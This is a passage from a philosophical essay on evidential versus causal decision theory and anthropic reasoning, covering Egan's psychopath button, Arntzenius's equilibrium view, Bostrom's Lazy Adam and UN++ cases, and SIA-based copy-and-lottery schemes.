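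The denials fit the tickle defence rather well. A student who knows that she kept her arm in the water to get a good result knows why her time went up, so she can no longer treat it as evidence about her heart. She can take the longer time as good news only if she overlooks her motive. This makes the students imperfect examples of evidential agents, who would use all their evidence, including evidence about why they were holding on. The experiment also does not establish whether the students chose to hold on longer. Someone who expects to bear the cold better may find it less painful, in which case her longer time is an effect of that expectation and not something she did to get good news.

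The second experiment concerned voting, where an expectation of this kind cannot change how anyone's arm feels. Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about an imaginary election. In the first, the result depends on how many of each party's own supporters turn out; in the second, it depends on voters attached to neither party. A single vote has the same causal effect under both theories, but only the first lets a supporter treat her own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people will turn out and win. Students who read the first theory were more likely to say they would vote. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of graduate students' notes, raises the obvious criticism that the votes were hypothetical, so the students gave up nothing by saying they would vote. The experiment also involves correlated voters rather than a hidden trait of one person, so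 it resembles the gene case less than the cold-water experiment does.

Later researchers have looked for the same behaviour in other tasks. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) models a person as having one mechanism that selects actions and another that draws conclusions from them, so an action can be worth taking partly for the conclusion it will prompt. The paper contrasts this with a "deflationary" view, on which apparent self-deception is only judgement biased by wishes. In the paper's experiment, participants sorted items into categories for money, and the amount of self-deception varied with the incentives. This gives the signalling model some support, though wishes could also grow stronger with the money at stake.

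Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, came closer to the philosophers' question. They suggested that people deceive themselves by treating a deliberate action as something they merely observe, and that they can do this only when it is unclear how much they are doing. In four experiments, participants tracked dots on a screen after being told that their speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. They shifted their speed in the flattering direction when feedback was vague, but not when it was precise. Both groups of researchers replaced the cold water with a new task, so their results extend the 1984 finding but do not directly repeat it. The 1984 study, which is still the closest to the smoking gene, tested 38 students.

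## The psychopath button: acting as a sign of who one is

The smoker with the harmful gene loses 100 whether or not she smokes. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan, 2005) describes a case in which a hidden trait harms the agent only if he acts. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them and is confident that he isn't one. But he believes that almost nobody except a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

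The following numbers are made up for illustration. Paul's probability of being a psychopath is 0.01 before he chooses, 0.95 supposing he presses, and 0 supposing he refrains.

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Refraining is worth 0 under both theories. For pressing they give

CDT: 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = +8.9

EDT: 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5

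So a causal agent who uses her first probability presses, and an evidential agent refrains. Egan thinks pressing is irrational because, when you have two options, you normally shouldn't take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, though he allows exceptions where an unlikely prize is large enough. Causal theorists meant their formula to express the advice to do whatever you expect to bring about the best results. In Egan's view, the formula conflicts with that advice here because it uses only the probabilities Paul has before he supposes anything about his act.

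Egan finds the same fault in other cases. If an infallible oracle tells you that a rabid dog will bite you, it makes sense to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Egan says CDT can instead recommend poisoning the neighbours' dogs, because you were confident beforehand that this would prevent a bite. In another example, Mary is a good shot and thinks she would hit Alfred if she fired, but most people who fire have a brain lesion that ruins their aim at the critical moment. Egan admits that some people don't find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot. But he reports that nearly everyone finds it irrational for Paul to press the button, and his argument needs only one such case.

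### Why EDT's advice looks better here

Egan had become a causal theorist because of cases like the smoking gene, and many people share his verdicts that one should smoke but should not press the button. Splitting the evidential difference between the acts into its two parts helps explain why. For the gene, the payoff part is +1 and the membership part is −60 with either set of weights. For the button, the split depends heavily on the weights. If the payoff part uses Paul's probabilities given that he refrains, it is +10 and the membership part is −104.5. If it uses his probabilities given that he presses, it is −94.5 and the membership part is zero.

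On the second calculation, the only reason not to press is that pressing kills the kind of person who presses. A psychopath who doesn't press stays alive, whereas a smoker who abstains from cigarettes only avoids bad news. Someone can therefore think it foolish to act just to avoid bad news and still refuse to press.

*Egan and Agents*, a paper that defends a revised form of EDT, contrasts the smoking and button cases by supposing in turn that the agent is in the relevant group and that they are not. Whether or not the smoker has the gene, EDT makes abstaining look safer than smoking when it isn't, so she can know in advance that the comparison will mislead her. If Paul is a psychopath, however, EDT correctly implies that pressing would probably kill him. It misleads him only if he is not a psychopath, in which case he misses a gain of 10 by following it.

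### An unstable decision

The figure of +8.9 depends on Paul's 0.01 probability of being a psychopath, which he can't keep if he notices which way he is leaning. With the numbers above, that probability is always 0.95 times his probability of pressing, so he can start at 1% only if he is about 99% sure that he won't press. If he calculates that pressing is worth 8.9 and begins to lean towards it, his probability of being a psychopath rises and the 8.9 no longer holds.

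| Probability that he presses | Probability that he is a psychopath | Causal value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05% | 1% | +8.9 |
| 5% | 4.75% | +4.8 |
| 9.6% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 30% | 28.5% | −21.4 |
| 100% | 95% | −94.5 |

If he becomes certain that he will press, CDT tells him to stop. If he then becomes certain that he won't, his probability of being a psychopath drops to zero, pressing is worth +10, and CDT tells him to press after all. Like the man fleeing Death in Damascus, he finds the other option better whenever he settles on one. Philosophers call such decisions unstable. He is indifferent when his probability p of being a psychopath satisfies

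−100p + 10(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. His probability of pressing is then 1/11 divided by 0.95, or about 9.6%.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, has no strong feelings about the intuition that Paul shouldn't press, and regards this instability as a better objection to CDT. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, but a causal agent in Paul's place regrets either decision as soon as she has made it. Arntzenius does not switch to EDT, because he thinks it breaks the same rule in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer knows that once she sees what is in the boxes, she will wish she had taken both.

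His remedy, which he takes largely from Brian Skyrms, is to let deliberation run until it settles. Paul raises his probability of pressing a little, rather than becoming certain of what he will do after one calculation. He then revises his probability of being a psychopath, calculates again, and continues until the calculation gives him no reason to change. If his steps are small enough, he settles at 1/11. (For a nearly identical case Arntzenius gives 9/110, but at that probability pressing would still be worth 1.) Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such equilibrium if there are finitely many acts and states and small changes in the agent's probabilities lead only to small changes in her revisions.

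There can be more than one. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent may take one of three boxes. One box is transparent and holds £100. A very good predictor has filled the other two according to which box he expected her to take.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
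| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

An agent who is sure that she will take the transparent box has no reason to change, since every box then holds £100. She also has no reason to change if she thinks she will take red with probability two thirds and green with probability one third, because each is then worth £110 to her. On Arntzenius's view, she should end up in the equilibrium with the higher value, where she is undecided between red and green.

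### What Paul should do at 1/11

At equilibrium, the theory requires Paul to be 9.6% confident that he will press, but it doesn't require him to press or to refrain. Arntzenius accepts that, on this view, decision theory assesses an agent's beliefs about her acts and not the acts themselves, and he calls this "odd, to say the least". Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, prefers to say that Paul should be in a state of indecision. Since Paul can't rationally settle on either act, some process below the level of his reasoning has to pick one.

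Ahmed, the defender of EDT who devised the bet on the past, asks how Paul could be about 90% confident of refraining when he is indifferent between the two acts. Schwarz gives two answers. The one that fits the case better is that an agent in an unstable decision has less control than usual over what he does. The other compares Paul to a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay, which can resolve to eat from one and be confident of doing so while still liking both equally. This comparison fails because a resolution to refrain would give Paul a reason to press, whereas the donkey's resolution gives it no reason to prefer the other stack.

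People who share Egan's intuition have more to object to. They think that pressing is irrational, but the equilibrium theory implies only that Paul should expect that he probably won't press. If he does press, he has broken no rule of the theory, although he is then 95% likely to die. An evidential theorist can calculate the loss. A 9.6% chance of an act worth −94.5 is worth about −9, and Paul could have had 0 by not pressing.

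The remedy also requires an agent who can observe his own inclinations. *Egan and Agents* reads the story as one in which Paul learns nothing about himself until he has pressed, and Lewis also thought that some people find out what they are like only by acting. For such a Paul, the deliberation never starts, the probability stays at 0.01, and CDT still recommends pressing. Schwarz replies that real agents know more about themselves than this, and that ideally rational ones presumably do too. He adds that a Paul who knew he was rational, and thought it rational to press, would expect to press and so could never have been 99% sure that he was safe. This is a good reason to doubt that the original story describes a rational agent. But real people know their own inclinations only partly, and one of them could easily press before he had adjusted his probability to reflect his inclination.

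### Is the intuition mistaken?

Some philosophers think that a causal theorist can simply press the button. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem and its relatives do not refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Ahmed still rejects CDT, because he thinks that other cases refute it. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) defends CDT while granting that the act it recommends seems absurd.

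One of Ahmed's arguments, which Schwarz discusses, adds a second button, B. It also kills all psychopaths, but it costs a small fee, and pressing it is no sign of being a psychopath. If Paul can only press B or do nothing, he should press B. If he has to choose between B and his original button, A, then A is better by the amount of the fee whether or not he is a psychopath, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should press A. If A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing, then A must be better than doing nothing.

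Schwarz answers that the value of A depends on the choice Paul faces. In his version a psychopath who presses A loses 90, and only a psychopath would press it. When Paul has to press one of the buttons, he becomes sure that he will press A and therefore that he is a psychopath, so A is worth −90 to him and B −91. When he can also leave A alone, he ends up 10% confident of pressing it, and A is worth 0. The two preferences rest on different beliefs, so they can't be combined into one ranking. This answers the argument, although it commits the causal theorist to ranking two acts differently depending on which other acts are available.

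Defenders of pressing can point out that causal theorists have always accepted that following their advice can be evidence of a bad outcome. Two-boxers expect to find an empty box and take both anyway. But a two-boxer still has the same reason to take both boxes once she is certain that she will, whereas Paul's reason to press disappears once he is sure that he will press. So even someone with no intuition against pressing needs to explain why Paul should act on his current 0.01 probability of being a psychopath and not on the higher probability he would have a moment later.

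In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions rather than outward acts. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood finds Egan's examples compelling and proposes a new theory that stays as close to CDT as possible.

### Equal credences for every act

*Egan and Agents* starts from EDT instead. When an agent knows that EDT would mislead her about some trait that her act can't influence, she should replace her conditional probabilities with "fictive" ones that are the same for every act. She uses these only for that decision, and her actual beliefs don't change. By default, the fictive probabilities are the plain average of her original conditional probabilities.

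The smoker's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 both become 0.5, so she smokes, and under the same rule she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Paul's probabilities of 0.95 and 0 both become 0.475, so pressing is worth 0.475 × (−100) + 0.525 × 10 = −42.25, and he refrains. If he also hates the thought of being a psychopath, as he does in the paper's example, that dislike now counts equally against both acts, while the danger of dying still counts only against pressing.

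The rule gives the verdicts that most people want, but because it uses the same probabilities for every act, it is CDT's formula with a different number. Paul should refrain if that number is above 1/11. The paper considers using his original 0.01 and rejects it, partly because he would then press. The argument therefore rests on using the average, which depends on how one counts the acts. Suppose Paul could refrain in ten ways, such as whistling or sitting down, each with a probability of 0 of being a psychopath. The average over all eleven acts is then 0.95/11, or about 8.6%, which is just under 1/11. Pressing is now worth about +0.5, so under the rule he should press, only because refraining was counted as ten acts instead of one.

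The paper allows an agent who fears disaster to give more weight to the higher probability, and even to use 0.95 for both acts. Paul would then avoid the whistling problem. But the paper leaves open how much weight such fears should get, and an agent who is free to choose the weight can reach either verdict.

### Price's reconciliation

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that the two theories need not disagree. He had earlier defended EDT with a case like the smoking gene, in which the state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. If he gives up chocolate only to avoid evidence that a migraine is coming, that motive explains why he abstains, so he can't conclude that he is free of the pre-migraine state. Most abstainers in the statistics presumably never wanted chocolate,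 and Coco has no figures for people who abstain for his reason. Price therefore thinks Coco should ignore the correlation and eat. Like the tickle defence, this argument relies on something the agent knows and the statistics leave out, but here it is his reason for acting.

The 2011 paper extends the idea by comparing causation with chance. Normally, if you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident of heads. Lewis made an exception for anyone with a reliable crystal ball. Ned Hall suggested instead that the ball shows the chances themselves to be strange. Price wants to treat causation the same way. If an act still makes a past fact more likely after the agent has allowed for everything she knows from her own standpoint, she should count the fact as causally dependent on her act. CDT and EDT then use the same probabilities. On Price's view, both recommend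 taking only one box when the predictor is practically supernatural, and both agree with traditional causal theorists in more realistic cases.

Price expects the complaint that he has only changed the meaning of "cause", and the button case shows why people make it. If Paul's pressing remains strong evidence that he is a psychopath, Price's proposal seems to imply that being a psychopath depends causally on whether he presses the button, even though he may have been one since childhood. If it doesn't, the probability that he is a psychopath stays at 0.01, and both theories value pressing at +8.9 and agree that he should press. *Egan and Agents* draws this second conclusion from Price's treatment of Coco and regards it as a reason to amend that treatment.

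Unlike Coco, Paul doesn't need to know anything about the people who refrain, because refraining is worth 0 to him whether or not he is a psychopath, and whatever his motive. He only needs the probability that he is a psychopath if he presses, which the paper says he has. But his motive for pressing matters as much as Coco's motive for abstaining. As with the figures in Newcomb's Soda, the 95% may not apply to someone who decides by calculation. If 10 people in 1,000 are psychopaths and all 1,000 press because they have calculated that it is worth 8.9, only 1% of those who press are psychopaths. If Paul knows that he would be pressing for that reason, he should press even according to EDT, provided that fewer than one in eleven of the people who press for that reason are psychopaths.

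## Lazy Adam and the copied lottery winner: changing how many observers there are

Paul's choice was evidence about what kind of person he was, but the number of psychopaths who had ever lived didn't depend on it. An agent who can bring people into existence, by contrast, can influence whether she counts as an early human, because that depends on how many people come after her. If she makes that number depend on some outside event, and forms her beliefs by the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she can become confident that the event will go the way she wants.

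In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom tests SSA with several cases of this kind, which he first published in 2001 in *The Doomsday argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe*. In all of them, the reference class contains every intelligent observer who ever exists.

### Adam, Eve and the deer

In Serpent's Advice, Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that if Eve has a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent argues that they needn't worry. If there are only ever two people, Adam and Eve were certain to be the first two. If there are more than two billion, a random person has less than one chance in a billion of coming so early. So even if the biological chance of pregnancy is one half, Eve should lower it to about one in a billion once she considers how early she comes. Bostrom supposes that Eve knows everything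 about human reproduction, and SSA still gives the same answer.

In Lazy Adam, the couple have a foolproof way of producing a child, and Adam is tired of hunting. They firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The prior chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. If it comes, there will only ever be two people. If it doesn't, there will be about two billion, and a random person has one chance in a billion of being among the first two. SSA therefore gives

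P(deer) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.99999

Once he has made the resolution, Adam can rest, 99.999% confident that a deer will come. Without the resolution, the number of his descendants doesn't depend on whether a deer comes, so his early birth is no evidence about it and the probability stays at 1 in 10,000.

To compare the decision theories, suppose that Adam gains 10 units of utility from an easy deer and loses 1,000 if he is expelled, and that he and Eve will stay childless if they make no resolution.

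| | Deer | No deer |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | 10 | −1,000 |
| Make no resolution | 10 | 0 |

Under EDT, the values are

Resolve: 0.99999 × 10 + 0.00001 × (−1,000) = 9.99

Make no resolution: 0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × 0 = 0.001

A causal agent won't make the resolution, because it can't make a deer appear and may get him expelled. If the groups are defined by whether a deer appears, the payoff part of resolving is −999.90 and the membership part is +1,009.89. With the other choice of weights, they are −0.01 and +10.00, because if Adam has made the resolution, he hardly expects to have to keep it.

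The resolution also has an ordinary causal effect, since it makes billions of people exist if no deer comes. That effect gives Adam his evidence, and the evidence is stronger the more people would exist. About 20,000 people in total would make the deer as likely as not. With two billion, he could demand a deer on each of the next two mornings and be 91% confident of getting both, but if he demanded one on each of the next three, his confidence of getting them all would fall to 0.1%. Bostrom estimates that ten mornings would take about 10^40 offspring.

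John Leslie objected that the reasoning behind Serpent's Advice works smoothly only if the future is already as good as settled, and that in an indeterministic world Eve should still worry. Bostrom disagrees that determinism matters here. In any case, the same reasoning applies to facts that are already settled. In another of Bostrom's examples, Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and later the couple resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. They can then be almost certain that it has been there since the shuffle. Schwarz gives an example in which no one resolves anything. A device will destroy humanity if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and secure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. People who reason from their early birth should be almost certain that the digit is even.

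### Rational but mistaken

Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't imply that Adam has magical powers, even though he seems to have them. Adam's resolution indicates a deer without causing one, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. Bostrom then imagines an outside observer who knows every fact about the world that Adam knows but doesn't belong to the reference class, and so has no early birth to explain. This observer should give the deer 1 chance in 10,000 whether or not Adam makes his resolution. Adam and the observer are both rational but have different information, and at least one of them will turn out to be wrong.

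Bostrom thinks it would be Adam. Suppose Adam really lived and never tried the scheme. To find out what would have happened if he had, Bostrom uses a simplified version of Lewis's theory of conditionals. Among the possible worlds where Adam makes the resolution, he looks for the one most like ours in its laws and its history up to that morning. In that world the deer are wherever they actually were, and no law connects them with Adam's family planning, so no deer would have come.

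Adam can follow this argument, but he can't use it because he doesn't know whether anyone will live after him. We know that he wasn't the last man, because we are here. Adam knows that any later people would know everything he knows and more, so he should adopt their opinion if they will exist. If he had made his resolution and learned that they would exist, he could be certain that no deer was coming.

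Bostrom argues that a rule can mislead Adam badly without being a bad rule. He compares Adam to the few prisoners in red cells, who lose when everyone bets on blue. Nobody blames the rule for their losses, and the first two humans are in a similarly unusual position.

Bostrom concedes that the comparison is harder here, because the total number of people is in question. Another difficulty is that the 99.999% depends on Adam being sure that his Eden is the only one. Suppose there were 10,000 separate Edens and every Adam made the resolution. About one Adam would get a deer, so an Adam who knew about the others wouldn't expect to be the one, even under SSA. We therefore can't support SSA here by saying that it is right about most Adams, as it is right about most prisoners.

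Adam also has to be sure that he will carry out his threat. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the plan fails and he and Eve remain the only people even without a wounded deer. Such a failure is far more likely than a wounded deer to be the reason the human race stays small, so the probability of the deer drops from 99.999% to about 1%. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has suggested that the stories are somewhat less troubling because they assume knowledge no one could really have. Bostrom suspects that realistic numbers only make the strangeness harder to see, and the arithmetic supports him, since 1% is still about a hundred times the prior chance.

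### A government that bargains with the stars

Unlike the story of Adam and Eve, Bostrom's next case might conceivably be acted out by real people. In the year 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Astronomers give each burst a 90% chance of happening. UN++ resolves to build, for every burst that happens, enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live by some factor m.

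If there are ten possible bursts and m is 1,000, the prior chance that none of them happens is one in ten billion. Each burst would make it a thousand times less typical to be born as early as the people of 2100, so SSA changes the odds of each burst from 9:1 to 9:1,000. The chance that none happens rises to about 91%.

A critic can now argue that because we could set up UN++, and would then have good reason to expect the bursts to fail, anyone who accepts SSA must think we already have power over gamma-ray bursts, which is absurd. Bostrom replies that being able to do something that would be evidence of a power doesn't mean we have the power. Our reason to expect the coincidence would come from actually carrying out the plan. If we don't carry it out, it is false that the bursts would have failed if we had.

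He adds that anyone who accepts SSA should be almost certain that no one will ever carry out such a plan. If UN++ did so, either a run of amazing coincidences would follow or we would be among the very first of an astronomical number of people, and both are extremely improbable. SSA therefore avoids predicting miracles, but the drawback is that people who have never looked at how governments work could predict from their birth rank alone that UN++ will never form, or will break its word.

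Bostrom says that noncausal theories such as EDT recommend that UN++ go ahead with the plan if the bursts are bad enough. A causal theorist rejects the plan, unless she thinks that a long enough run of coincidences between the resolutions and the bursts would amount to causation. In that case UN++ should adopt the plan if it expects to, since it then has reason to think the plan will work, and should not adopt it if it expects not to. Paul had the opposite problem with his button, since each choice looked worse as he came to expect it.

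Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't give Adam magical powers, but he still calls its remaining implications "deeply counterintuitive". Eve should still think she has almost no chance of becoming pregnant, and Adam should still expect the deer to appear. Bostrom's other example is Quantum Joe, who is alone in the universe and has built a device that outputs a random digit from 0 to 9, with each equally likely. Unless it outputs a zero, a second machine will make ten thousand clones of him. Under SSA, Joe should be 99.9% confident of a zero, although he knows that the chance according to quantum physics is 10%.

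This seems to break the Principal Principle, Lewis's rule that one's confidence should match the known chances. Bostrom replies that Joe's knowledge of his own place in history falls under the same exception as the crystal ball. So Joe can consistently accept both the principle and SSA, but it is no easier to believe that he should bet against the physical chances.

### Redrawing the reference class

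Bostrom avoids this conclusion by allowing a reference class narrower than all observers, which depends on more of what a person knows about her own place in the world. He divides people's lives into brief stretches called observer-moments. Adam's class might then contain only observer-moments in which a person knows she is one of the first two humans. His descendants are never in that position, so they drop out of the calculation. Everyone left in the class is as early as Adam whether or not the deer comes, so the probability that it comes goes back to 1 in 10,000.

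The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this remedy gives bad results in other cases, including some that matter to Bostrom. As in the earlier jacket cases, a class this narrow stops people from learning anything about the coin from the colour of their jackets, even when God creates equally many people on heads and tails. Bostrom thinks that science in a very large universe needs this kind of inference. Somebody in such a universe will make almost any observation, so an observation can support one theory over another only if a larger share of observers make it on the first theory. To keep that inference and still avoid the conclusion about the deer, Bostrom seems to need a wide class for the jackets and a narrow one in Eden.

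Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing prior probabilities. Reasonable people start from different priors but can still agree when the evidence is strong. Likewise, a conclusion that holds for a wide range of reference classes is safer than one that holds for only a few. Carlsmith accepts that this helps a little, but objects that nobody has explained what a reference class represents, whereas a prior at least represents how confident someone is about something. Without such an explanation, the only reason to draw the line between Adam and his descendants is to avoid the conclusion about the deer. Bostrom says that anyone willing to accept the conclusions about Adam and Eve may keep the universal class.

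### The boulder and the puppy

Carlsmith has his own version of Lazy Adam. You wake up alone in the world except for a puppy, and a boulder is rolling towards it. You can't reach the puppy, but you have a button that creates a trillion people. You firmly commit to pressing the button if the boulder doesn't swerve. If the prior chance of a swerve is one in a million, and puppies aren't in the reference class, SSA implies that you should be about 99.9999% confident that the puppy will live.

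Carlsmith thinks the puppy is doomed. He accepts acausal control in some cases, but he doesn't believe it works on the boulder. If an almost infallible predictor had put a force field around the puppy if and only if he foresaw that you would press a button, Carlsmith would tell you to press it.

An outside observer who watched a thousand people face the predictor would find live puppies beside those who pressed and dead ones beside those who didn't. She could learn of this correlation without knowing anything about her own place in the world. But if she watched a thousand people make threats to boulders, she would see almost all the boulders roll straight on. The correlation between threats and swerves exists only in the beliefs of the person making the threat. An evidential theorist can therefore reject the boulder trick without giving up one-boxing, but she has to do it by rejecting SSA,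 because if she believes that her commitment makes a swerve likely, EDT requires her to act on that belief.

### Why the trick fails under SIA

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), Adam adjusts the odds of the deer coming according to how many people would be in his situation in each case. He knows that he is the first man, and there is only one first man whether or not the deer comes, so the odds don't change.

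Adam gets the same result if he reasons in two steps, first ignoring his birth rank and then taking it into account. The table gives the odds of a deer against no deer.

| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring birth rank | 1 : 9,999 | 1 : 9,999,000,000,000 |
| Knowing that he is among the first two | 1 : 0.00001 | 1 : 9,999 |

Under SIA, an Adam who didn't know his birth rank would favour the crowded future by an extra factor of a billion, because it contains a billion times as many people he might be. Learning that he is among the first two lowers the odds of the crowded future by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. For the same reason, the probability of Eve's pregnancy stays at one half and the probability of Joe's zero stays at 10%.

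SIA avoids these problems, but Bostrom thinks its own consequences are worse. He imagines two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion times as many. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" who follows SIA tells them not to bother, since the bigger universe is a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković also argued against SIA in a 2003 reply to the physicist Ken Olum. Carlsmith responds that SSA leads to equally presumptuous predictions in other cases, and that a philosopher who bets against a fair coin before anyone has tossed it is in a worse position than one who bets on a big universe.

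### Copies who wake up later

SIA favours worlds with many people in your situation, so the obvious way to exploit it is to create more of them. Carlsmith tries this in the puppy case. You set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room, if and only if the boulder swerves. Then you enter a sealed white room yourself. In the following table, the prior chance of a swerve is again one in a million.

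| | People in your situation if it swerves | People in your situation if it doesn't | Probability of a swerve under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you enter the room | 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| In the room | about a trillion | 1 | 99.9999% |
| After all but one of you are gone | 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |

Carlsmith explains the changes by applying SIA to person-moments, his name for observer-moments, instead of to whole lives. Before you enter the room, you know you are outside it, and none of the copies are. So you should expect the boulder to roll straight on. Inside, you can't tell yourself from the copies, and nearly all the person-moments like yours belong to worlds where the boulder swerved. If the machine then destroys all the copies but one, or merges them into a single person, whoever walks out should expect to find a dead puppy.

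He compares this to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Under SIA, her confidence in heads is one half on Sunday, one third when she wakes during the experiment, and one half again on Wednesday, when it is over. On Wednesday, she wouldn't expect to be rich even if the plan had been to wake her a million times in the event that she won a lottery.

If the machine lets everyone out without merging them, SIA seems more troubling. You can foresee that you will go into the room, become convinced that the puppy is alive, and then almost certainly find that it isn't. You might want to leave yourself a note saying that the puppy is dead, but if the boulder does swerve, the note will mislead a trillion copies. Carlsmith thinks whether to leave it depends on whether you care only about your original self being right or about the copies as well. He prefers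 SIA to SSA here because a follower of SIA, when she sets up the machine, doesn't expect it to save the puppy, whereas a follower of SSA would pay for the button.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) had already used copying and merging to raise a more general puzzle. The agent is a computer program with a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. She suspends herself before the draw. If the ticket wins, her computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them all for ten seconds to see that they have won, and then merges them into one. If it loses, she wakes up as a single copy. If every copy counts equally, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that she will wake to see that she has won. After the merger, she remembers winning and notices nothing odd. It seems that anyone with a little spare computing power could use this method to make herself likely to end up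 rich.

Yudkowsky is reluctant to believe this, but he doesn't like the alternatives either. Bostrom suggested to him that the lottery player should expect to be a winner five seconds after waking and a loser after fifteen. But a copy who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, so if the chance of winning is 99.9% at five seconds, ordinary probability theory makes it 99.9% at fifteen too. Accepting Bostrom's answer means no longer calculating later expectations from earlier ones in this way.

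Carlsmith gives the same answer as Bostrom and can explain why the rule fails. The rule assumes that one person passes through both moments, whereas applying SIA to person-moments means counting, separately at each moment, how many others are in the same position. This is close to another of Yudkowsky's options, denying that there is any fact about which future person will be oneself. He finds that option hard to accept too, because a selfish person who believed it should be able to jump off a cliff without fear, knowing that someone else would hit the ground.

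One could instead deny that a trillion identical copies count for more than one. Yudkowsky replies that the copies could each see a slightly different detail and then forget it before merging, so that they would count as different people for those ten seconds. He also points out that quantum physics avoids the problem. When a quantum state branches, the branches divide the original weight, so a trillion branches together have no more weight than the one they came from. Nobody knows why copies of a program should obey a similar rule. The 2011 essay *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* tries to replace the question of what the lottery player should expect with the question of which trades she would accept, such as giving up a chocolate bar now so that her copies get two each if she wins. Her answers then depend partly on how much she cares about her copies.

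### The copied lottery winner

The white-room trick and Yudkowsky's lottery trick share a weakness. The copies wake up somewhere new or see that they have won, so their situation differs from the agent's when she makes her plan. Under SIA, she therefore gives her ticket its ordinary chance of winning until the copying has happened. Lukas Finnveden removes this weakness in a comment on Paul Christiano's essay *EDT with updating double counts*.

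Finnveden's agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. She can give it $10 now or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $100. She can also cheaply make copies of herself in whatever state of mind she likes. She considers a plan that Finnveden calls "buy and copy". Under this plan, she would buy the ticket and do nothing more if it loses. If it wins, she would give the $100 to the charity and then make 1,000 copies of herself in exactly her current state of mind, wondering whether to adopt the plan.

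Before she considers her own situation, the plan is worth 1% of $100, or $1. Under SIA, she then weights each outcome by the number of people who would be in her situation.

| | Prior chance | People in her situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket wins | 0.01 | 1,001 | 10.01 |
| The ticket loses | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

P(win | buy and copy) = 10.01 / (10.01 + 0.99) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91

Value of buy and copy: 0.91 × $100 = $91

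Value of giving directly: $10

An agent who follows both SIA and EDT therefore buys the ticket. The plan is attractive only because of the copying. With ten copies it would be worth exactly $10, the same as giving directly, and with eleven it would be worth more.

The copies must have the same information as she does at the moment of choice, because SIA counts only people who share it. If each copy woke to a message saying that she was a copy, the chooser would see no message and could rule out being one. There would then be one person in her situation whether the ticket won or lost, and the plan would be worth $1. Without such messages, the chance that she is a copy is 10/11 if she adopts the plan. If she is a copy, the draw is over and the charity already has its $100, so almost all of the $91 is money that someone else has already given.

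This is why a causal agent who follows SIA gives the $10 directly. If she is a copy, her decision doesn't affect the charity. If she is the original, the ticket still has a 1% chance of winning, so buying it replaces a $10 gift with an expected gift of $1. Buying is therefore worse by $9 if she is sure she is the original, and still worse by about 82 cents if she thinks the chance of that is only one in eleven. In the evidential calculation, if the groups are defined by whether her number wins or loses, the payoff part of buying is −$9 and the membership part is +$90.

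Suppose a hundred people adopt the plan and one of them wins. Counting copies, 1,100 people have then been in the position of choosing, and 1,001 of them, or 91%, were right to think that the ticket had won. But the charity has received $100 instead of $1,000. The agent's belief is as accurate as it could be, and she goes wrong by treating it as a reason to buy the ticket. In Lazy Adam, by contrast, SSA gives the agent a belief that would be false in almost every Eden where anyone tried the scheme.

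The case weakens Carlsmith's reason for preferring SIA, at least for an evidential theorist. In his example, a follower of SIA did not want to set up the machine with the white rooms. Once the copies share her present state of mind, she wants to set it up and will pay $10 for the chance.

SSA can have the same problem with this plan. If the agent and her copies were the only observers, everyone in the reference class would be in her situation whether she won or lost, and SSA would leave the chance of winning at 1%. But if the class also includes eight billion other people, a win makes the share of observers in her situation about 1,001 times as large, and SSA also values the plan at about $91. A follower of SSA can avoid this by narrowing the class to people in exactly her own situation, but that has the drawbacks already described. Finnveden later added that he believes a related scheme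 also works against EDT combined with SSA.

### What a defender of SIA can say

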